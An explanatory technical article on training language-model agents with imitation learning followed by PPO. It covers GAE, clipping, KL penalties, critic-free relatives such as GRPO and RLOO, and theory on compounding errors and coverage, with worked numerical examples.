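# Imitation learning followed by PPO for language-model agents: how much the second stage adds and how it fails

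## How a language model is trained to act by imitation and then PPO

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads text from an environment such as a game, website or computer shell, writes a reply containing a command, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. Developers usually start from a base model that can already write text and follow instructions, then train it to act in two stages. In the first stage, called imitation, the model learns to copy demonstrations of the task. In the second, the model makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

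Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later applied it to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced openly in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. In RLHF, developers fine-tune a model on human-written answers, train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then use PPO to train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Those systems gave one answer to one prompt, whereas an agent makes a series of decisions and often gets a single score at the end. Imitation needs expensive demonstrations, and PPO needs a great deal of computing and careful tuning, so developers have to know how much PPO adds to imitation and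 how it can fail.

### One episode of a text game

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) includes a full transcript of one attempt at a small game from TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. The goal given in the prompt is to take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with it, open the chest and take out a calendar.

| Turn | What the model reads | What the model writes | Reward |
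|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A studio with a locked chest and an open case that holds a keycard; the player carries nothing | take type J keycard from case | 0 |
| 2 | The player now has the keycard | unlock type J chest with type J keycard | 0 |
| 3 | The chest is unlocked | open type J chest | 0 |
| 4 | The open chest contains a calendar | take Quote of the Day Calendar from type J chest | 1 |

Each row is one turn, made up of an observation from the environment and the model's whole reply to it. The four turns form one episode. The game doesn't list the legal commands, so the model has a limited number of steps to find wording that the game accepts. The reward of 1 comes only with the last command and doesn't show which of the earlier commands mattered. Much of PPO is designed to work that out.

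### The task as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes such a task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action in one state leads to the next, a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Here the policy is the language model itself, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training looks for weights that maximise the expected total reward,

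$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over episodes that the policy produces.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on what comes next. A single screen of the game does not meet that condition. The third observation in the table mentions an unlocked chest and a keycard, but not the goal, and the game keeps a full map of its rooms that the player never sees. Wang and Ammanabrolu therefore treat the task as partially observable and give the model the whole history,

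$$h_t = (u, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t),$$

where $u$ is the task prompt, $o$ an observation and $a$ a reply. This history serves as the state. A language model takes it in without any special design, since the history is simply the text in its context window.

Most implementations follow single-answer RLHF in treating every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and all the text up to that token as the state. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this fits agents badly. Within a reply, each new state adds a single token to the previous one, but at the end of a reply the next state also includes a whole block of text from the environment. The network that predicts future reward must handle both kinds of step, which Li and colleagues think pushes its predictions towards an average. They instead treat the full history up to the end of an observation as the state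 and the entire reply as one action.

The choice also changes the effect of a discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward keeps about 90% of its weight at the first turn if there are ten turns, but only about 0.004% at the first token if there are a thousand tokens. Li and colleagues report that their token-level runs needed a discount of exactly 1, while 0.99 worked well at the turn level. Wang and Ammanabrolu found a milder effect in token-level PPO on short TextWorld games. After 30 rounds of training, success was 78% with a discount of 1 and 66% with 0.99, with all other settings equal.

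In Li and colleagues' experiments on WebShop, a simulated online shop, turn-level PPO raised the average reward by only 0.01 to 0.03 over token-level PPO, which might be due to variation between runs. The gains were larger on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from 1.93 to 2.29 with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 2.90 to 3.74 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Two environments are weak evidence for a general rule, and token-level PPO remains the common form. The formulas below apply to both versions, with $t$ counting tokens in token-level PPO and turns in turn-level PPO.

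### The imitation stage

The imitation stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as behaviour cloning when the examples are sequences of actions. Someone collects transcripts of successful episodes. People may write them, a stronger model may produce them, or the environment may supply them, as TextWorld does with a correct solution for each game it generates. Training then lowers the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

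$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}).$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th token of the transcript and $K$ is the transcript's length. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for action tokens and 0 for tokens from the prompt or the environment. Apart from the mask, this is the supervised loss in *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework. A demonstrated token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and nothing if it is 1.

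The mask keeps the model from being trained to predict the game's own output. Without it, a transcript with long room descriptions and four short commands would mostly train the model to write room descriptions. The token that ends each reply has to stay in the loss. Huang and colleagues point to a common shortcut that uses the same token for "end of text" and for the padding that fills out a batch. The mask then hides both, and the model often fails to learn when to stop. They studied summarisation, but the mistake would do at least as much harm to an agent, because its environment typically executes a command only once the reply has ended.

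The imitation loss does not include a reward. It weights every demonstrated token equally, whether the token determined the outcome or was part of an unnecessary step, and it covers only situations that occur in the demonstrations.

This stage produces the imitation policy. PPO can also start directly from the base model, but an agent that never succeeds never receives a reward to learn from, and starting from an imitation policy solves this problem. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that their base model solved none of the tasks in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and they fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations before starting PPO.

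### One iteration of PPO

Each iteration begins with the current model playing a batch of episodes. The trainer saves a copy of this model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and records the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The model samples its replies with some randomness because it can't learn about commands it never tries. Wang and Ammanabrolu set the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, to 0.7, and use batches of 256 in their PPO runs.

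The reward then comes from the environment in a game, and can come from automatic tests in a programming task. When each token counts as an action, the trainer assigns the reward for a turn to the last token of the reply and zero to all other tokens. Episodes that reach a length limit need a separate rule. For example, the PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of any response that reaches the maximum length.

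A second network, the critic, then predicts how much reward is still to come from each state. Developers typically build it from a pretrained language model and replace the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, $V_\phi(s_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. The critic trains alongside the policy on the squared error

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\right)^2\right], \qquad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \gamma^l r_{t+l},$$

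where $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward that actually followed from step $t$ onwards and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the steps in the batch. The critic makes PPO expensive. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four large models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference model and a reward model. An agent whose environment does the scoring can do without the last.

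#### From predictions to advantages

The advantage of an action is how much better things turned out than the critic expected. PPO usually estimates it by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. GAE starts from the critic's surprise at a single step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

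which is positive when the reward received plus the prospects after the action exceed the prospects before it. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so the next value is 0. The advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count towards an earlier action.

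In an episode of three turns with a final reward of 1 and a discount of 1, the critic might predict 0.3 before the first turn, 0.5 before the second and 0.8 before the third.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reward $r_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surprise $\delta_t$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
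| Advantage with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and each turn's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that turn. The first turn gets the most credit because the critic's prediction was lowest then. With $\lambda = 0$, each turn gets credit only for the change in the critic's prediction right after it, and the second turn gets the most credit.

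The difference is starker when the same episode fails and the final reward is 0. The advantages with $\lambda = 1$ are then −0.3, −0.5 and −0.8, so PPO discourages all three actions. With $\lambda = 0$ they are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.8, so PPO encourages the first two actions, because the critic's value estimate rose after each, and discourages only the third. This identifies the bad action much more precisely if the critic's estimates are right, but reinforces mistakes if they are wrong.

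In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. With $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate critic introduces no systematic error, but the estimates are noisy because luck later in the episode affects the estimate for every earlier action. Lower values reduce the noise but rely more on the critic. They developed the method for simulated walking robots, whose policies start out random.

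A language model starts with a much better policy, and the balance between bias and variance seems to shift in favor of a high $\lambda$. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on single-turn conversations with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, each reduction lowered the reward. For agents, Li and colleagues fix $\lambda$ at 1 when each token is an action and prefer 0.9 when each turn is, which makes sense because a token-level episode has many more steps. All of this assumes that the critic is roughly accurate, which it often isn't over long episodes.

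#### The clipped update

PPO now changes the policy so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative ones less likely. Collecting episodes is slow, so it takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the model no longer matches the copy that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

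which starts at 1 and moves as the weights change. The objective, which training maximises, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

The function $\text{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. A common value for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

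Suppose an action in the example's second turn had an old probability of 0.40 and an advantage of 0.5, and a few gradient steps have raised its probability to 0.56. The ratio is then 1.4, so the unclipped term is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The minimum is 0.60 and stays there even if the action becomes more likely, so this action no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is −0.5 instead, the two terms are −0.70 and −0.60. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore stops an action's update only after its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, and it does not prevent larger moves. The ratio here is already past the limit of 1.2, and updates from other actions in the batch can raise it further.

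Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because otherwise the same model gives the same token slightly different probabilities and the probability ratio does not start at 1. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one to four gradient steps per batch is usual. With only one step, the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

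How much the clip matters depends on the setting. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit on updates averaged −0.39. In single-turn RLHF, Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip was active less than 5% of the time and that they could remove it without noticeable harm. Turn-level PPO clips much more often because it uses the ratio for a whole reply, which is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 50 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the reply becomes about 64% more likely, which is well outside the clip range. Li and colleagues see the frequent clipping as a benefit because it limits updates on turns where the policy has shifted sharply.

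PPO often combines the policy and critic losses into one objective, $L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L_V + c_2 S$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights and $S$ is an optional entropy bonus that keeps the policy's choices varied. The critic usually has a higher learning rate than the policy. Li and colleagues found that it had to be about five to ten times higher, or training stalled or diverged. After the gradient steps, the updated model becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and collects the next batch.

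#### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. Over hundreds of batches the policy can still end up far from where it began. To hold it back, PPO for language models usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the imitation policy, or of the base model if there was no imitation stage, and unlike $\pi_{\text{old}}$ it stays fixed throughout training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. For an individual token, the term lowers the reward if the token is more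 likely under the policy than under the reference and raises it if the token is less likely.

This subtraction happens during scoring, before GAE, so the critic learns to predict the penalized rewards, and the advantages reflect the penalty too. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token whose probability has risen from 0.40 under the reference to 0.56 receives a penalty of 0.05 × 0.34, or about 0.017. That is small beside a final reward of 1, but a hundred such tokens in one episode would bring a total penalty of 1.7, more than the reward.

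*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where the model's score rises without the answers getting better. The right strength for the penalty therefore depends partly on how far the developers can trust the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of training on preference data, set this strength, $\beta$, to 0.05 in most runs. Lowering it to 0.0325 helped with larger reward models but not with smaller ones.

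In Wang and Ammanabrolu's early tests on TextWorld, agents did better with a larger penalty for departing from the reference model, even though a game that checks its own winning condition is harder to exploit. With other settings fixed, success after 30 rounds rose from 43% at $\beta = 0.001$ to 66% at 0.005 and 78% at 0.01. Those runs used a single small model and one type of game, and Wang and Ammanabrolu still list 0.001 as the default for their main PPO experiments. The penalty also changes the optimal policy from a pure reward maximiser to a reweighted version of the reference model.

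### GRPO, RLOO and rejection sampling

Many recent agents use a relative of PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced one of them, contains a formula that covers the whole family, imitation included. In simplified form, each method moves the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where the gradient term is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely and $c_t$ is a coefficient that sets how hard to push. In imitation the data are demonstrations and $c_t$ is always 1. In PPO the data are the model's own attempts and $c_t$ comes from the advantage, so it can be negative. The relatives differ mainly in how they obtain $c_t$ without a critic.

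Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. In the usual version every token in the attempt receives this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss and leaves the reward alone. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the differences from the mean are zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

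REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the average of the others,

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

and in its basic form uses neither a critic nor a clip. The same four attempts get advantages of 1 and about −0.33.

Rejection sampling, or best-of-n, draws several answers and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. A developer can use it just to choose an answer at inference time, or can also fine-tune the model on the chosen answers with the imitation loss. Fine-tuning this way is the closest method to PPO that needs no reinforcement learning algorithm, but it does not directly train the model to avoid failed attempts.

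Results for one algorithm do not necessarily hold for another. In single-turn preference tasks, Ahmadian and colleagues found that both RLOO and plain REINFORCE, the simpler method it builds on, beat PPO. On small TextWorld games, Wang and Ammanabrolu found that PPO did best, raising a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15% to 88%, compared with 51% for RLOO and 18% for GRPO. A plausible reason is that an agent's turns contribute unequally to the outcome. GRPO gives every command in a winning episode the same credit, including wasted ones, while a good critic can give more credit to the command that won. But GRPO did improve Wang and Ammanabrolu's programming agents, so the ranking may depend on the environment as much as on the algorithm.

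### The test environments

Six environments recur in experiments on imitation and PPO for agents.

- TextWorld generates text adventure games in which the agent explores rooms, handles objects and completes quests, with the number of rooms, objects and steps set by the experimenter.
- ALFWorld is a text version of a simulated household with six types of chore, such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge.
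- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent searches, clicks through pages and buys a product that should match a written request.
- Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares and a wrong push can be impossible to undo.
- FrozenLake is a small grid game in which the agent crosses ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in the standard version it sometimes slips in an unintended direction.
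- SWE-Gym consists of real programming tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features in existing Python projects, with automatic tests to check the agent's changes.

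## What theory says the PPO stage can add

When the imitation policy plays an episode, its own commands determine what it reads next, and one wrong command can lead to a room that no demonstration covers. PPO trains the model on the situations it reaches itself, and trains it to maximize a reward instead of copying demonstrated actions. Theorists have studied how much these differences help, mostly in settings much simpler than a real language model.

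### How imitation errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that small errors can become very costly over a long task. Suppose that an episode has $T$ steps, that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that the imitation policy departs from the expert's action with average probability $\eta$ in the states the expert visits. Its expected total reward then satisfies

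$$J(\pi_{\text{imit}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - T^2\eta.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a single mistake can spoil. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks do produce losses that grow with the square of $T$. It cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Suppose the program errs 5% of the time when given the correct previous item. Over 20 items, it would average one error if it were always given the correct previous item, but about six if it worked from its own predictions, because an error would then persist until another one canceled it.

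If any mistake makes the agent fail and mistakes are independent, a policy that is right at each step with probability 95% completes a 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. At 98% per step, the success rate is 67%, so a gain of three percentage points per step nearly doubles it. Over 100 steps, the same two policies would succeed 0.6% and 13% of the time.

Most mistakes are not fatal, though. A badly worded command in TextWorld usually just wastes a turn. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then at most $uT\eta$, provided that $\eta$ is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$.

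Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower the error rate in those states. The current policy plays some episodes, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the trainer adds these examples to the demonstrations and repeats the imitation stage. PPO also learns from states that the policy reaches, but it uses a reward instead of the expert's labels. It therefore doesn't need an expert to be available throughout training, but DAgger's guarantee does not carry over, because PPO has to infer the right action from rewards.

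### When long episodes do not hurt imitation

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) replied in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic loss is not inherent in behaviour cloning. They analysed the log-likelihood loss and looked at errors over whole episodes. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, their bound has the form

$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\pi_{\text{imit}}) \le c\,R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

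Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $c$ is a constant. The episode length does not appear in the bound.

This is compatible with the older theorem. A longer demonstration contains more examples of good decisions, so $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps might bring the error rate per step down to about $1/(nT)$. The older bound then limits the loss to about $T^2/(nT) = T/n$. If each step can earn a reward of at most 1, the largest possible total is $T$, so the loss is at most about $1/n$ of that total, however long the episode is.

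The result assumes that the maximum total reward does not grow with the length of the episode, which is true of a single reward for success. It also assumes that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as a language model does, and that the set of possible policies includes the expert, which is doubtful when a small model copies people or a much larger model. If the expert's choices vary, the error generally shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound is too loose to give a useful number for a language model, because $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the number of weights and runs to billions, while developers may have only hundreds of demonstrations.

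*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the model cannot represent the expert, next-token training can magnify the error of the best available policy by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. In the worst case, no efficient change to the training method is likely to do substantially better. Compounding error is therefore a stronger argument for PPO when demonstrations are scarce, the model cannot match the demonstrator, or mistakes are hard to undo. The argument is much weaker when the model is capable and has plenty of demonstrations.

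### The best policy under a KL penalty

Even a perfect imitation policy only matches its demonstrator. PPO with a KL penalty aims at a different policy, which can be written down exactly. Let $\tau$ be a whole episode, $r(\tau)$ its total reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the imitation policy. With no discount, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

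Now define a reweighted version of the imitation policy,

$$\pi^*_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

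$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*_\beta$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, present this result for single texts. They interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

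A choice between two commands shows how the reweighting works. Suppose the imitation policy goes east with probability 0.8, which earns nothing, and opens a chest with probability 0.2, which earns 1. With $\beta = 0.5$:

| Command | Imitation policy | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go east | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| open chest | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

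The products add up to 2.28, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The best policy still goes east about a third of the time because of the penalty. Its average reward minus the penalty is 0.41. Always opening the chest would earn 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, leaving 0.20, no better than the imitation policy. With the penalty weakened to $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy opens the chest 99.98% of the time.

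In a game without chance events, the model's replies determine the whole episode, so the formula applies directly. In the slippery version of FrozenLake, the policy can't change the probability of slipping, so the best policy reweights each action by its expected future reward, including later penalties, rather than by the episode's final score.

With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the sequences with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the objective that would remain even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, because a language model should keep a range of outputs. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. This objection is weaker for an agent, which may need only one good way to complete a task. However, the agent still needs some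 variety during training to discover better actions.

The formula also gives an episode zero probability if the imitation policy does, however large the reward. PPO could not learn from that episode anyway, because the model would never produce it. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros arise mainly from sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. But very small probabilities are common, and in practice they cause almost the same problem.

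### Why PPO needs some early successes

In theory, the KL-penalised optimum can be far better than the imitation policy, but it is difficult to find. If an imitation policy completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05, the best policy under the penalty would succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

If an agent succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, a batch of 256 attempts contains at least one success with probability $1 - 0.9999^{256}$, or about 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of batches, every reward is zero. Once the critic has learned to predict zero, the advantages in those batches are also zero, so they give PPO no signal for favoring promising commands over useless ones. If more imitation learning before PPO raises the success rate to 5%, a batch contains about 13 successes on average.

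Sampling at a temperature below 1, such as the 0.7 that Wang and Ammanabrolu use, can make this worse because it favours likely tokens more strongly. If a needed token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, sampling at 0.7 produces the needed token 0.14% of the time.

The gradient shows the same problem. With a success-only reward and no KL penalty,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid \text{success}\right],$$

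where $p$ is the probability of success. Raising $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.05 makes the factor in front 500 times larger. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result. For a given input, the expected gradient vanishes when the standard deviation of the reward under the model is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. With a success-only reward, that standard deviation is 0.01 at a success rate of one in 10,000 and 0.22 at 5%. Razin and colleagues also found that such gradients are common in practice and make learning extremely slow. Of the remedies they explored, an initial phase of supervised fine-tuning was the most promising. This is the formal case for a warm start.

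Developers of recent agents still rely on this reasoning. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains an agent to write database queries with GRPO. On hard questions, every attempt in a group failed, which gave GRPO no signal, so the developers first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, some of them from a teacher model. The same reasoning applies to PPO, because a critic can't distinguish better actions from worse ones if every attempt ends the same way. A reward for partial progress would also ease the problem, but it would give the policy more ways to exploit the reward.

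### How the starting model limits the search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this argument into a lower limit on computation. They define a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and the supremum is, in effect, the largest value the ratio takes. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. In the example with the chest it is about 3.2. If a single successful episode has a probability of one in 10,000, it is close to 10,000.

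Their theorem covers any algorithm that can obtain responses only by sampling from the starting model or a version of it with other weights. Such an algorithm must draw on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ or $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ samples, whichever is smaller, unless it checks the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses. This simplified form assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a model with many adjustable features. The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among a great many bad ones, so the algorithm must either search blindly through the possible weights or keep sampling until the good response appears.

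Foster and colleagues call exploration in PPO passive because nothing in it favours new kinds of response. Active methods, which seek informative responses, can greatly reduce the number of reward checks, but they can't avoid the computation that sampling requires. Adding an exploration bonus to the training loss does not solve the problem either. Foster and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, that no method that explores only by sampling from its trained policies can always be efficient in both reward checks and computing time. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the starting model and, in its first phase, checks the reward only of those that differ enough from earlier ones.

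Coverage worsens quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose the imitation policy chooses the right command with probability 0.5 at each of 20 turns, and the best policy always chooses it. The ratio is only 2 at each turn, but over the whole episode it is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm whose efficiency depends on the ratio at each turn. It has to return to points in the middle of an episode and explore from there, which is easy in a text game with saved states but usually impossible on a live website. Standard PPO starts each episode from the beginning, so the ratio for the whole episode applies. Imitation can greatly reduce that ratio. Raising the probability of the right command from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the success rate over 20 turns from about one in a million to 36%.

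*The Coverage Principle* (2025) helps explain why likelihood training prepares a model so well for PPO. Next-token training implicitly improves coverage, and coverage generalises faster than the cross-entropy loss developers normally monitor. Two imitation checkpoints with similar losses can therefore differ in how much PPO can improve them. A developer could compare them by sampling many attempts at each task and counting the tasks with at least one success.

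*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) distinguishes problems the starting model already has a reasonable chance of solving from those on which it does hardly better than random. Improving the model on the latter may take exponentially many iterations. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, any algorithm may in the worst case need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the starting model overall.

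*The Coverage Principle* calls good coverage in the starting model necessary and sufficient for post-training methods to succeed, but a particular algorithm may still use it poorly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that even with good initial coverage, the quantities controlling how fast policy-gradient methods converge are not guaranteed to stay favourable during training. A policy can become less likely to produce some good responses as it learns to produce others. Best-of-n sampling avoids this risk because it leaves the starting model unchanged.

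### When checking is easier than generating

Reinforcement learning sometimes beats direct likelihood training even when both use the same data, which is harder to explain. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this in preference training in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Developers can train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, or they can use RLHF, which first trains a reward model on those pairs and then trains the policy against it. The reward model can't add any information about people's preferences that isn't in the pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent sets of functions and training optimises both exactly.

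Some methods have the model generate its own answers and then train it to prefer the demonstrations to them. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for one simple version, the expected update is identical to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The extra term, which comes from the model's own answers, has the same form as reinforcement learning with an equal reward for every answer, so it averages to zero. Training a model on its own answers therefore helps only if the rewards contain useful information.

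The two routes gave different results, though, when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise internet posts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In the offline version, they used a fixed set of human comparisons. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely changed the result, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from extra samples.

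Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In a maze, a few examples may be enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but copying a good policy directly requires examples of the right direction in every part of the maze. A simple reward model narrows the search to policies that do well under some simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds one of them.

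Swamy and colleagues tested this by making generation and checking about equally hard. With two-word summaries, the advantage of online training shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when they scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference. To check that score, a model would have to know the reference, and it could then write the reference out as its summary. Both results fit the explanation, but the experiments covered only summarization and used DPO rather than PPO.

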